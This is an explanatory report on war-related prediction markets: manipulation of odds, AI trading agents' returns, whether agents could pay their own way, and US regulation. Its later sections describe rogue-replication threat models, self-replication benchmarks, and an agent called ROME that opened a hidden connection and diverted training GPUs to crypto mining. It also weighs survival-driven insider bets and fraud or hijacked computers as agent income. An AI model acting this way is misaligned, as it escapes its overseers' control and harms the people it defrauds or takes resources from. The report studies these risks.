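A false record also only needs to last until the contract pays out. The one in Myrnohrad lasted less than a day, which was long enough. The dispute over the Beit Shemesh missile stayed open for almost a week, which gave people time to check the facts but also gave the bettors time to threaten Fabian.

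## Can the odds themselves push a crisis along?

Someone who can't change an event or the record that settles bets on it can still change the odds by trading. This is price manipulation if the aim is to move the price that others see. The manipulator may expect to lose money on the bet but want something else from it, such as a headline or a frightened opponent.

### From a large trade to a military alert

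Walberg (2026) gives a hypothetical case in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market*. An anonymous buyer spends millions of dollars on contracts that pay out if Israel strikes Iran, and the odds rise from 25% to 60% within hours. Financial news sites report that markets now expect war, and analysts take the jump as a sign that insiders know something. Iranian officials can't tell whether the buyer is a gambler, a defence contractor with inside knowledge or a foreign government. Ignoring a real leak could be disastrous, so they disperse their forces and put air defences on alert. Israel may then mistake those precautions for preparations to attack.

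An alert can get people killed even if nobody is about to attack. In January 2020, Iranian air-defence crews expecting an American strike shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. That alert had nothing to do with betting, but a false alert could lead to the same mistake.

An alert can also prevent an attack, because a commander who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off a raid. *Price as Focal Point*, the 2026 paper on how people react to these markets, describes how a public forecast can either cause the event it predicts or prompt people to prevent it. Observers often cannot tell afterwards which happened. A false alarm is probably most dangerous when each side fears that the other will strike first, because waiting then seems riskier than acting.

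How far the odds and the real risk push each other up depends on how strongly people react. Suppose a manipulator keeps the odds 20 points above honest traders' estimate, and every ten-point rise in the odds adds one point to the real risk. The false 20 points add two points of risk. Honest traders raise their estimate by those two points, which lifts the odds again and adds another 0.2, and so on. The total is

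20 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points.

If every ten-point rise added five points instead of one, the total rise would be 20 points, and a 10% risk of war would become 30%. Nobody has measured this reaction for a military crisis. *Price as Focal Point* treats its size as an open question even for elections, where there is far more data.

### Deliberate signals and accidental alarms

Walberg mainly worries that a government would do this on purpose. Political scientists have long argued that threats are believable when leaders give something up or put something at risk to make them. In James Fearon's account, a leader can either spend money up front, for example by moving troops, or make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Sending an aircraft carrier group costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes weeks. Walberg suggests that a secret $3 million bet, perhaps placed through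 a friendly financier, might frighten an opponent almost as much, though he names no government that has tried it.

The low price is also the plan's weakness, since an opponent who knows that $3 million can buy a spike in the odds has a reason to discount it. The commander in the earlier examples raised the chance of an attack tonight from 5% to 34% after a sharp jump in the odds. Say that such jumps come on 50% of attack nights and 5% of quiet ones. If manipulators cause false jumps on another 5% of quiet nights, a jump is only five times as common before an attack, and the estimate should rise to

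(0.05 × 5) ÷ (0.05 × 5 + 0.95) ≈ 21%.

That is still high enough to justify waking the radar crews, though it would be a poor reason to attack first. Manipulation would therefore make the odds a less useful warning, but ignoring them would still be risky.

A government planning a surprise attack might instead sell "Yes" shares to keep the odds low. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned of both dangers in 2003, saying that manipulation of the Pentagon's planned market could create a false sense of security or alarm.

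A government that bluffs through the market can also trap itself. Walberg points out that once newspapers report a high chance of war, voters at home see the number too, and a leader who never meant to attack may look weak for not attacking.

The odds can give a false alarm even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. An airline might buy "Yes" shares to offset what it would lose if a war closed the airspace on its routes, or a trading agent might misread a satellite photograph. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) mentions a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Some people suspected propaganda, but the trader may have just thought that Trump would win. The motive is also unclear for a trader known as 25xp, who bet about $40,000 that Benjamin Netanyahu would remain Israel's prime minister after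 the October 2026 election. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports that the newspaper Haaretz suggested these bets may have been meant to influence the odds.

An accidental alarm may be harder to stop than a deliberate one. A government that placed a bet to send a false signal can privately tell the other side that it was false. If a gambler or a malfunctioning agent moved the price, neither government knows that there is a false signal to explain.

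### How long a false price lasts

American elections provide the oldest evidence. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines apparent manipulation on the betting site TradeSports. On 15 October 2004, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. The price had largely recovered about five minutes after the attack began. A smaller attack that September moved the price by 13 points, and its effect took about 45 minutes longer to wear off.

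The October attack used only about $20,000, and the Wall Street Journal covered it. A full-page advertisement in that paper cost $200,000. If the trader wanted publicity, the quick correction didn't matter.

Rhode and Strumpf also looked at New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and newspapers printed the odds. They found 46 accusations of manipulation, sham bets or bluffing. In presidential races, prices moved 2 to 12 cents around the alleged manipulations and returned to their earlier range within days. Because accusations don't prove manipulation, one of the two economists ran a test in 2000, making eleven bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, and choosing the side at random. The bets came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading in that market. Half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within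 twelve. When the economist bet on only one of Iowa's two separate contracts on the same election, the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the bets for news.

A much larger experiment found that manipulating prices can have lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, then convertible into charitable donations. They pushed the price up by five points in some markets, down by five in others, and left the rest alone. Prices moved back fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets resisted manipulation better if they had more traders and more activity, or if another forecasting site covered the same question. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

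These markets were tiny, averaging 27 traders, and no push cost more than about $2. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. A fall from 54 to 10 with no news is obviously strange, and people rush to buy. That is mildly reassuring about war contracts, because a five-point rise that lasts two months is unlikely to alarm a general, and a forty-point rise attracts people who will bet against it.

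Hanson argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a market that contains informed traders and someone who wants the price at a particular level. If the other traders know roughly which way the manipulator tends to push, they allow for it, and the manipulation has no effect on average. They can't allow for the unpredictable part, but informed traders can profit from the pricing errors it creates, which gives them a reason to learn more. The extra information can improve the price by more than the manipulator harms it. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that two laboratory studies confirmed the theory. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, report laboratory evidence against the view that these markets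 withstand manipulation.

The theory depends on traders who can find out the truth, and few can do so about a secret military operation. An analyst can check an election price against polls, but the people who know that no raid is planned for tonight are mostly officials who aren't allowed to trade on it. A 2026 essay, *Polymarket is Making Wars More Dangerous*, gives the example of someone who moves the odds of NATO intervention from 15% to 35%. A trader who bets against the move has to be confident that the buyer is not an insider. The essay adds that losing a few million dollars may not deter a government that regards the loss as cheap propaganda.

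Smart and colleagues used a computer simulation to ask how rich a manipulator would have to be. They gave a hundred simulated traders good but imperfect information about an election, and added one rich trader who always valued the contract about ten points too high. The rich trader needed around 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. In a simplified version of the model, the error that remains once prices settle is

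the manipulator's share of the money × how far the manipulator's valuation is from the truth.

If traders with 40% of the money value a contract ten points too high, its price will be four points too high. Someone who wanted to keep a 10-cent contract at 30 cents could buy as if the event were certain. That overstates the contract's value by 90 points, so they would need 20 ÷ 90, or 22%, of the money. That share would be a huge sum in a presidential election market but might be quite modest in a market on one night's air strike. The formula also assumes that the other traders are right on average, so a market full of people guessing at a secret could be easier to move.

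### The cost of holding a false price for an hour

Suppose a thinly traded war contract is priced at 10 cents, the true chance is 10%, and other traders offer 2,000 "Yes" shares at each cent from 11 to 30. A manipulator who buys them all gets 40,000 shares at an average of 20.5 cents, for $8,200. To keep the price at 30 cents, the manipulator must then buy every share offered at that price, and the cost depends on how many people sell. The expected loss in the table is the money spent minus 10 cents per share, the average value of a share held until resolution.

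| Shares that others sell each minute at 30 cents | Shares bought in total | Money spent by the end of the hour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | $8,200 | $4,200 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $26,200 | $16,200 |
| 10,000 | 640,000 | $188,200 | $124,200 |

Other traders' beliefs matter more than the size of the first purchase. If they think an insider is buying, they won't sell, so the false price costs almost nothing to maintain. Their suspicion therefore makes it cheaper to raise a false alarm, though it also makes it harder to profit by causing an event.

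Figures from real markets are similar to those in the two lower rows. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles that quoted odds. A five-point move was typically accompanied by about $5,200 of one-sided trading in the least prominent fifth of markets and about $57,000 in the most prominent fifth. If the amount grows in proportion to the move, a 20-point move takes roughly $21,000 in the least prominent markets and $228,000 in the most prominent.

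Obscure markets cost less to move, but the press is less likely to quote their odds. Ibrahim and Zaki found nearly 45,000 sudden moves of at least five points, and the press quoted the affected market's odds within a week after only 1.4% of them. The figure was 0.55% for the least prominent fifth and 6.9% for the most prominent. A market's existing prominence predicted coverage far better than the size of the move did. Dividing the cost of a move by the chance of coverage gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per quoted move, whether the market is obscure or famous. A manipulator would lose less than that, because the money buys shares that still have some value. The moves also may not have caused the coverage, since the same news may have attracted both traders and reporters.

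Journalists will probably quote odds more often. Ibrahim and Zaki list agreements that bring event-market data to the Wall Street Journal, CNN, CNBC and Fox.

### Has a government ever acted on the odds?

No documented case has turned up of a government or armed force moving troops, raising an alert or changing a plan because of event-market odds. However, Matthew Motta of Boston University told Military Times that "folks in the military may see movement on a prediction market as intelligence", and that an adversary could exploit this. Matthew Wein, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, said in the same article that a foreign government could plausibly build a bot to watch every Polymarket contract on Iran for unusual trades. Neither gave an example of an armed force that had reacted to market movements.

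The lack of a known case is weaker evidence here than it would be for a stock exchange, because armed forces rarely publish their reasons for an alert. The influence of the odds would also be hard to separate from that of everything else a commander sees. Walberg notes that before the attack on Iran in February 2026, analysts were also following satellite images, carrier movements and officials' remarks, and energy prices were reacting to rumours.

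The best evidence that people act on public odds comes from finance. *Price as Focal Point* describes how the implied chance of a cut in American interest rates in June 2024 fell in one day from about 50% to 19.4% after a high inflation figure, and how traders and companies used such odds to revise their plans. Those people had money at stake on interest rates and could adjust in minutes. An air force has better sources than a betting site, and its mistakes have serious consequences, so it should react less to the odds. A small militia or a poorly informed government has fewer other sources and might rely on the odds more.

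The earlier steps in Walberg's chain are well supported, since traders can move prices and journalists sometimes quote them. The step from the odds to a military decision is plausible, but so far only argument supports it.

### Faster corrections and faster alarms

AI agents could help correct false prices sooner. Within seconds, an agent can compare a jump on Polymarket with the odds on other exchanges, flight records and the local press, and sell if nothing supports the jump. Many such agents would put a manipulator in the bottom row of the table. But bots that look for mispriced contracts already did a large share of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, and the false prices still lasted for weeks. A bot can only correct a price it can recognise as wrong, and it may have no more information about a secret operation than anyone else.

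Bots that copy suspected insiders have the opposite effect if they copy a manipulator by mistake. They hold up the false price at their own expense by buying at 30 cents, and they give the manipulator a way to make money. Someone who bought 40,000 shares for $8,200 and sold them all to copying bots at 30 cents would make $3,800 before fees, so an agent trading only for profit could start a war scare as a side effect. Manipulation is seldom profitable without such followers. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the TradeSports trader would have lost more than 10% by buying back immediately after the October attack, and gained at most 4% by doing so after the September one.

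In the simulation by Smart and colleagues, moderate copying of the market price hardly slowed the recovery from a false price. When every ordinary trader adopted the market price as their own estimate, the error faded more slowly and the price swung up and down.

AI systems that read the odds without trading could spread a false alarm too. *Price as Focal Point* notes that financial data services already show market odds on their screens, that AI tools increasingly summarise those screens, and that trading programs use the same odds to make decisions. Systems that read the same odds may react the same way at the same time, without having agreed to. The paper warns that this could leave less time to correct a mistake.

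One danger is that a single trade could look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose a jump in the odds is twice as common before an attack as on other nights, which should raise the commander's estimate from 5% to about 10%. Now suppose the commander receives an AI summary of the news, an AI analysis of oil prices and an alert from a monitoring bot, all of which are based on that jump. Someone who treats them as independent will multiply by two three times and arrive at

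(0.05 × 8) ÷ (0.05 × 8 + 0.95) ≈ 30%.

Automated readers would also remove some of the protection of obscurity. Reporters ignore nearly all moves in little-known markets, but a bot like the one Wein describes would check every contract on Iran, including those whose prices a few thousand dollars could move. Its operators could require a second source or wait to see whether the price holds. Waiting an hour would have exposed both attempts to manipulate prices on TradeSports, but it would also lose an hour of warning if a real military attack were coming.

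## Could an AI agent earn enough by trading to pay for itself?

Most AI agents that have traded in public tests have lost money, but a few results from 2026 are much better.

### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* gave each of six AI models $10,000 of real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices, its own holdings and the results of its recent bets. It could then search the web, write notes for later and trade, with at most 15% of its account in any one market. From 9 February the models also traded real money on Polymarket.

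| Model | Return on Kalshi, 57 days | Return on Polymarket, 4 weeks | Trades on Polymarket | Settled Polymarket bets that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 95 | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | −1.85% | 18 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 127 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 86 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% | 155 | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0% | 0 | none |

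All six lost heavily on Kalshi, mostly by betting on the weather. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of the positions that settled there were weather bets, so the losses are weak evidence of how well the models would judge a war. Models that did more research on the web did no better. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, after 17 days of good predictions, but five days later it lost 9% of its account in one session when several related bets failed.

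The average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%, or 1.4% without the model that never traded. *Prediction Arena* compares this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure is probably too high, because the six accounts there together fell by only about 12% between 14 February and 9 March. The models still did much better on Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole site instead of 29 set series of contracts. But some may have had small losses because they didn't bet much.

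Four newer models traded simulated money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket, the best return in the whole test, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%. Three days is too short to tell skill from luck, and simulated orders always go through, whereas real orders often fail because nobody takes the other side. Newer models have since replaced all ten models tested.

### Live trading since then

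The best-documented profit comes from a much smaller account. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May. It finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%, after 236 orders and $26.31 in fees. Most of the gain came from a few trades, and without the three best and three worst it was 24%. The agent avoided contracts with ambiguous rules and types of question that language models handle badly, which any real trader could also do. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm, so the exchange had an interest in the result.

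These accounts include exchange fees but not computing costs. The agent made 1,605 forecasts to earn $160.67, so computing costs of ten cents a forecast would have used up nearly all of the profit. A forecast costs the same whether the trader then bets $2 or $2,000, so an agent needs to make fairly large bets to cover its computing costs. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a commercial service charged $8 for a single forecast in July. An agent that makes 5 cents on each dollar it bets would have to bet $160 to recover that $8.

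Agents have done worse in cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days in February and March. All used the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, and each called it about a hundred times a day. A second group traded from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money.

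Share-trading agents have had a similar problem. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents on the 56 largest American companies. The agents earned roughly what the market earned and gained nothing from their choice of shares. They picked out the right kind of news but acted on it too late, and they earned just as much when they were given no headlines. Large companies' shares are a hard test because professionals with faster information trade them all day, whereas an obscure event contract may have only a few amateurs to trade against.

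The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, says the founder made roughly $1.9 million before the company existed, so it is unclear how much of the trading the AI did.

Skill is a likelier explanation for this win than luck. If every bet is fair, the chance of turning $35 into $1.9 million is at most 35 in 1.9 million, or about 1 in 54,000, whatever strategy the trader uses. If a million people tried, around 18 might succeed by luck, but hardly anyone would keep risking most of their winnings for that long. South Park Commons says Preseen's bot has also won a public forecasting tournament against 163 others and come third out of 1,283 in another. If the win did come from skill, a very good system can already earn many times its running costs.

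### Forecasting as well as the professionals

Forecasting contests give a better idea of AI skill than one person's winnings, because everyone answers the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the summer of 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points.

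The professionals are still slightly ahead by some measures, and four of them beat every individual bot. The average bot is much weaker than the best. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, the professionals won by 12 points.

Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, but argued a year earlier that AI could not yet compete with the best human forecasters.

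To profit, an agent has to forecast more accurately than the market price, which already reflects the opinions of professionals and other bots. Gu and colleagues compared AI models' forecasts with prices on past Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro were slightly more accurate than the price, while two versions of GPT-5.5 were less accurate. In simulated trading, the three more accurate models made between 27 and 39 cents for each dollar staked. The simulation assumed they could buy at the quoted price without moving it, which is realistic only for small bets.

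### Why a good forecast can still lose money

Kalshi's main trading fee takes much of a small advantage. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give the fee per share for an order that goes through immediately as

0.07 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price in dollars. At 50 cents this comes to 1.75 cents. Suppose an agent correctly puts the chance of an event at 53% when the last trade was at 50 cents. If the cheapest share on offer costs 51 cents, the agent pays 52.75 cents for something worth 53. Its three-cent advantage has shrunk to a quarter of a cent, and a larger order would wipe it out by pushing up the price.

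An agent pays a quarter of that fee if it posts an offer and waits for somebody to accept it. But often nobody does, and other traders are most likely to accept when they know something the agent doesn't.

Arora and Malpani tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small, old model, on replays of four past Kalshi events, and it lost 2.8%. A program that made occasional random trades lost only 0.13%, mainly because it traded little. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls made 1.7%. Four events are too few to show that the rule works, but they illustrate how an agent that trades constantly on weak forecasts can do worse than one that hardly trades.

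The size of each bet also matters. If an agent considers two contracts, it might correctly estimate that the first, at 50 cents a share, has an 80% chance of paying out. It might also estimate a 13% chance for the second, at 10 cents a share, when the true chance is 2%. Its forecasts are much more accurate overall than the prices, but if it bets $100 on each contract, on average it gains $60 on the first and loses $80 on the second, because $100 buys 200 shares of the first and 1,000 of the second.

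Gu and colleagues' solution is to buy shares in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. The gaps here are 30 points and 3 points, so the agent might buy 300 shares of the first contract and 30 of the second. It would then expect to gain $90 and lose $2.40. If f is the forecast and q the true probability, the expected profit from buying 2(f − p) shares, before fees and without moving the price, is

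2(f − p)(q − p) = [(q − p)² − (q − f)²] + (f − p)².

The part in square brackets measures how much more accurate the forecast is than the price, and the last part measures how far apart the two are. A trader can therefore profit from a forecast that is less accurate than the price, as long as it correctly shows whether the price is too high or too low. If the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, a trader who believes the chance is 90% is further from the truth than the market but still makes an average of 10 cents a share by buying "Yes". Similarly, one version of GPT-5.5 in the simulation was less accurate than the prices but made 17 cents per dollar staked.

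An agent can learn some of these lessons from old data. When it learns by live trading, every mistake costs real money. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent with a live Polymarket account, considers such training infeasible at large scale.

### Wallets and payments for agents

A profitable agent also needs somewhere to keep its money and a way to spend it. Ordinary brokers now offer part of this. In September 2026, the American investing app Public announced that customers' AI agents could trade event contracts through Kalshi, according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The account belongs to a customer the company has identified, so the agent can trade but has no money of its own.

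An agent with the key to a blockchain wallet can spend the money itself, and Marino and Juels list several services that make this easy. AgentKit, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent create a wallet, send digital money and set up smart contracts. x402, introduced in 2025, lets a website answer an agent's request with a price and deliver the data once the agent has paid in digital dollars. Also in 2025, a group of payment companies introduced AP2, a common set of rules for payments by agents. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have built their own services. An agent with winnings in digital dollars could pay some suppliers directly from the same wallet.

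Marino and Juels identify three new kinds of harm that could follow, which they call autonomy, automaticity and anonymity. The first two are dangers described earlier. Autonomy means that nobody can stop the payments, and automaticity means that smart contracts pay helpers automatically, even helpers who don't know they are working for a machine. Anonymity means that it is hard to trace a payment to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent made it.

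Their most relevant example is an agent that trades ordinary cryptocurrency and uses the profit to rent computers for a cyberattack. Each trade is legal and looks like millions of others, so nobody has a reason to act until the attack begins. Some projects let agents run on decentralised networks, in protected hardware, so no single company can switch them off.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that these protections are incomplete, because an agent that needs ordinary money must usually go through an exchange that checks its customers.

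A well-known example of a rich AI agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT in 2024 and promoted it online. Its holding rose above $1 million in value. The gain came from publicity rather than forecasting, and the chatbot's human creator was still looking after it.

### Can an agent keep itself running?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described how agents outside human control might spread. Someone would steal or publish a capable model, or the model would copy itself out of its developer's computers. The agents would then earn money, buy computing power to run more copies of themselves, and hide from anyone trying to shut them down.

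The METR researchers found no decisive barrier to this process producing enough agents to do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They were writing about future models, not those of 2024. They considered fraud a likely source of income, and estimated that 5% of the proceeds of one type of email scam would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

Later tests broke the process into smaller tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025, with twenty groups of tasks on obtaining computing power and money, copying a model, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on fifteen groups when it had ten attempts at each task. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably. The institute reported in December 2025 that the success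 rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Those tests are more than a year old, and today's models can do much longer tasks. But the tests used simplified settings, and passing each part separately is easier than covering running costs from earnings for months. No public test has shown an agent doing that without help.

One agent did try to use computing power to make money without permission. *Let It Flow*, a technical report published at the end of 2025 that drew wide attention in March 2026, describes the training of ROME, an agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team found out when a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. They first suspected an ordinary security breach, but the alerts kept returning. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic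 occurred when the agent was using tools and running code.

ROME had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba cloud server to an outside computer. It had also diverted some of the graphics chips meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, or doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. Nobody had asked it to do either. The team attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results and can lead it to try unexpected actions.

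The incident shows that an agent can start a money-making activity without instructions, but not that it was trying to support itself. The report does not include the amount earned or describe any attempt to spend the coins. Mining on graphics chips rarely earns enough to cover the cost of renting them, so it mainly benefits someone using another person's hardware.

### How much capital would it need?

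An agent that lives on its investments has to earn its yearly running cost, C. If its yearly return after fees and losses is r, the capital it needs is

K = C ÷ r.

An agent that costs $20,000 a year to run needs $200,000 in capital to pay for itself at a 10% annual return. Renting one high-end AI chip around the clock costs about $20,000 a year at $2.28 an hour, roughly what cloud companies charged in 2025. The best open-weight models need several such chips. An agent can instead pay a company for access to a model, but the company can then close the agent's account.

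| Yearly return after fees and losses | Capital needed for one chip ($20,000 a year) | Capital needed for eight chips ($160,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400,000 | $3.2 million |
| 10% | $200,000 | $1.6 million |
| 30% | $67,000 | $533,000 |

An agent that already has $200,000 would not need forecasting skill. American shares have returned about 10% a year on average over the long run, so the agent could buy an index fund and cover the $20,000 in a typical year, but for most agents the obstacle is getting the $200,000.

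A bad year can also ruin the plan. If the agent lost 16%, as the best model in *Prediction Arena* did on Kalshi in eight weeks, and then paid its bills, its $200,000 would shrink to $148,000. It would need a 13.5% return the next year to cover its costs, and more to recover the loss.

Event markets can require much less capital because the money comes back quickly. The agent in the earlier example had costs of $50 a day and made 5 cents on each dollar it bet, so it had to stake $1,000 a day. If its average bet lasts ten days, it needs only $10,000 to keep betting at that rate. It would earn $18,250 a year, a return of more than 180% on its capital. An agent with a small account and a real advantage could do this, but it would have to find another $1,000 of good bets every day.

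### What one secret is worth

An agent with inside information could do without almost all of that capital. If it buys "Yes" shares at 10 cents and they win, its profit is nine times its stake, so a winning bet of about $2,200 would cover a year's costs of $20,000. Earning the same amount at a 10% return would take $200,000, about ninety times as much.

Van Dyke's alleged profit of $409,881 would pay to run the same agent for about twenty years. Invested at a 10% annual return, it would earn nearly $41,000 a year, enough to run two such agents indefinitely. The wallets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective flagged as possible insiders in military markets won an average of about $53,000 each, enough to run one agent for two and a half years.

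A single win like this could keep an agent running long after the crisis was over, whereas a person who got rich from a leaked raid date might stop and spend the money. An agent that is running out of money also has a strong reason to gamble. If it has $2,200 left and will shut down next month without more, a risky bet on a suspected secret may be its best chance of survival. The models in the simulated insider-trading tests were in a similar position, and they used the tip more often when survival was at stake.

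### Why a hundred copies would not earn a hundred times as much

An agent that can pay for itself might try to copy itself, but the copies would compete for the same bets. Suppose a "Yes" share costs 30 cents, the event's true chance is 40%, and the price rises by a cent for every 200 shares bought. An agent can buy 2,000 shares before the price reaches 40 cents. It pays an average of 35 cents a share and expects to gain $100 before fees. Ten copies with the same forecast can buy only the same 2,000 shares between them, so each expects to gain about $10.

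If the agent found a thousand such bets a year, they would bring in $100,000, enough to support five agents at $20,000 each. Ten copies sharing those bets would earn $10,000 each, half of what each costs to run. Extra copies add income only if they find bets that the first agent would have missed. The profit from trading on a leaked secret is limited in the same way, however many copies know it.

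A trading strategy can quickly outgrow its market. Preseen's founder turned $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, which meant doubling his money about every two weeks. Another seven months at that pace would have made around $100 billion, more than four times what all traders spent on event contracts in October 2026.

Competition from other people's agents will probably reduce these profits further. If many traders use equally good models, they will correct a wrong price within minutes, and most of the gain will go to whoever is fastest. An agent could then forecast very well and still earn too little to pay for its computing.

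### Easier ways to earn $20,000

An agent needs no starting capital to do paid work. To cover a cost of $20,000 a year, it would have to earn about $55 a day, which is less than many programmers charge for an hour. Current models can often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but their work is still uneven. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. But plenty of paid work has a lower standard than Epoch AI's.

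Finding customers may be harder than doing the work. Anyone who wants a program written can rent the same model directly, so an independent agent has to offer something extra or charge little more than its computing costs. Running a business also takes other skills. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, gave staff discounts when they asked, and lost money. Later versions of the shop did better.

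Some crimes would pay more than trading. In 2024, the FBI received about 21,000 complaints about frauds in which criminals use email to trick companies into sending them money. Reported losses came to $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint, which would cover the $20,000-a-year agent's costs for more than six years. Criminals keep less than their victims lose, because banks recover some payments and accomplices take a share. Still, one successful fraud of average size could bring in more than most honest trading agents would make in years.

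Stealing cryptocurrency suits an agent better in one respect, because the whole crime can take place on computers. Researchers working with Anthropic reported in December 2025 that AI models had examined 2,849 recently launched smart contracts in a simulation and found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 to a thief. The computing for one of the models cost $3,476, so that model would barely have made a profit. Models have become much better at finding software flaws since then, but the people and programs that fix them have also improved.

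An agent can also reduce its costs. If it takes over somebody else's computers, as ROME did on a small scale, it may need almost no income until the owner notices. Relying on a willing supporter would be safer, and an agent that entertains people or promotes a popular token might find one.

An agent that only has to cover its bills has little reason to choose war contracts over any of these unless it has found secret information or can influence the outcome.

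## Which war bets does the law allow, and who answers for an agent's trade?

On 4 December 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) approved a rule that replaces a flat ban on war contracts with case-by-case review. The rule covers only exchanges registered with the agency, which leaves out Polymarket's international platform, where most betting on war takes place. Insider-trading law, by contrast, applies to the trader wherever the exchange is. But it usually requires proof of what the trader knew or intended, which is hard to provide when a program made the trade.

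### From a flat ban to a review

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which added what lawyers call the special rule to the Commodity Exchange Act. The rule lets the CFTC block an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. Congress wrote that the CFTC "may" make this finding, so the agency is not required to make it.

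The CFTC went further the next year with Regulation 40.11, which bars exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" any of the five activities. The law firm Cahill points out that the CFTC neither defined the activities nor required the public-interest finding that Congress had asked for, and that nearly every attempt to apply the regulation has led to a dispute.

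The best-known dispute was about elections. In 2023 Kalshi tried to list contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC blocked them, arguing that election betting was gaming and was illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled in *KalshiEX v. CFTC* that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. She did not consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC abandoned its appeal in May 2025. The ruling showed that an exchange could beat the CFTC in court over what "involve" and "gaming" mean, but it did not legalise war contracts, since a contract on an invasion plainly involves war.

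While that case was under way, the CFTC proposed to declare all five kinds of contract automatically contrary to the public interest. Under new leadership, it withdrew the plan in February 2026. In its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), it instead returned to the wording of the special rule, under which it "may" block a contract after examining it. The December rule keeps this approach.

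### What the December rule covers

According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a contract "involves" war only if its settlement depends on an event in a war, the war's extent, or a contingency within it. A contract on whether one country will bomb another clearly meets this test, but one on the month-end price of oil does not, no matter how much a war may affect that price.

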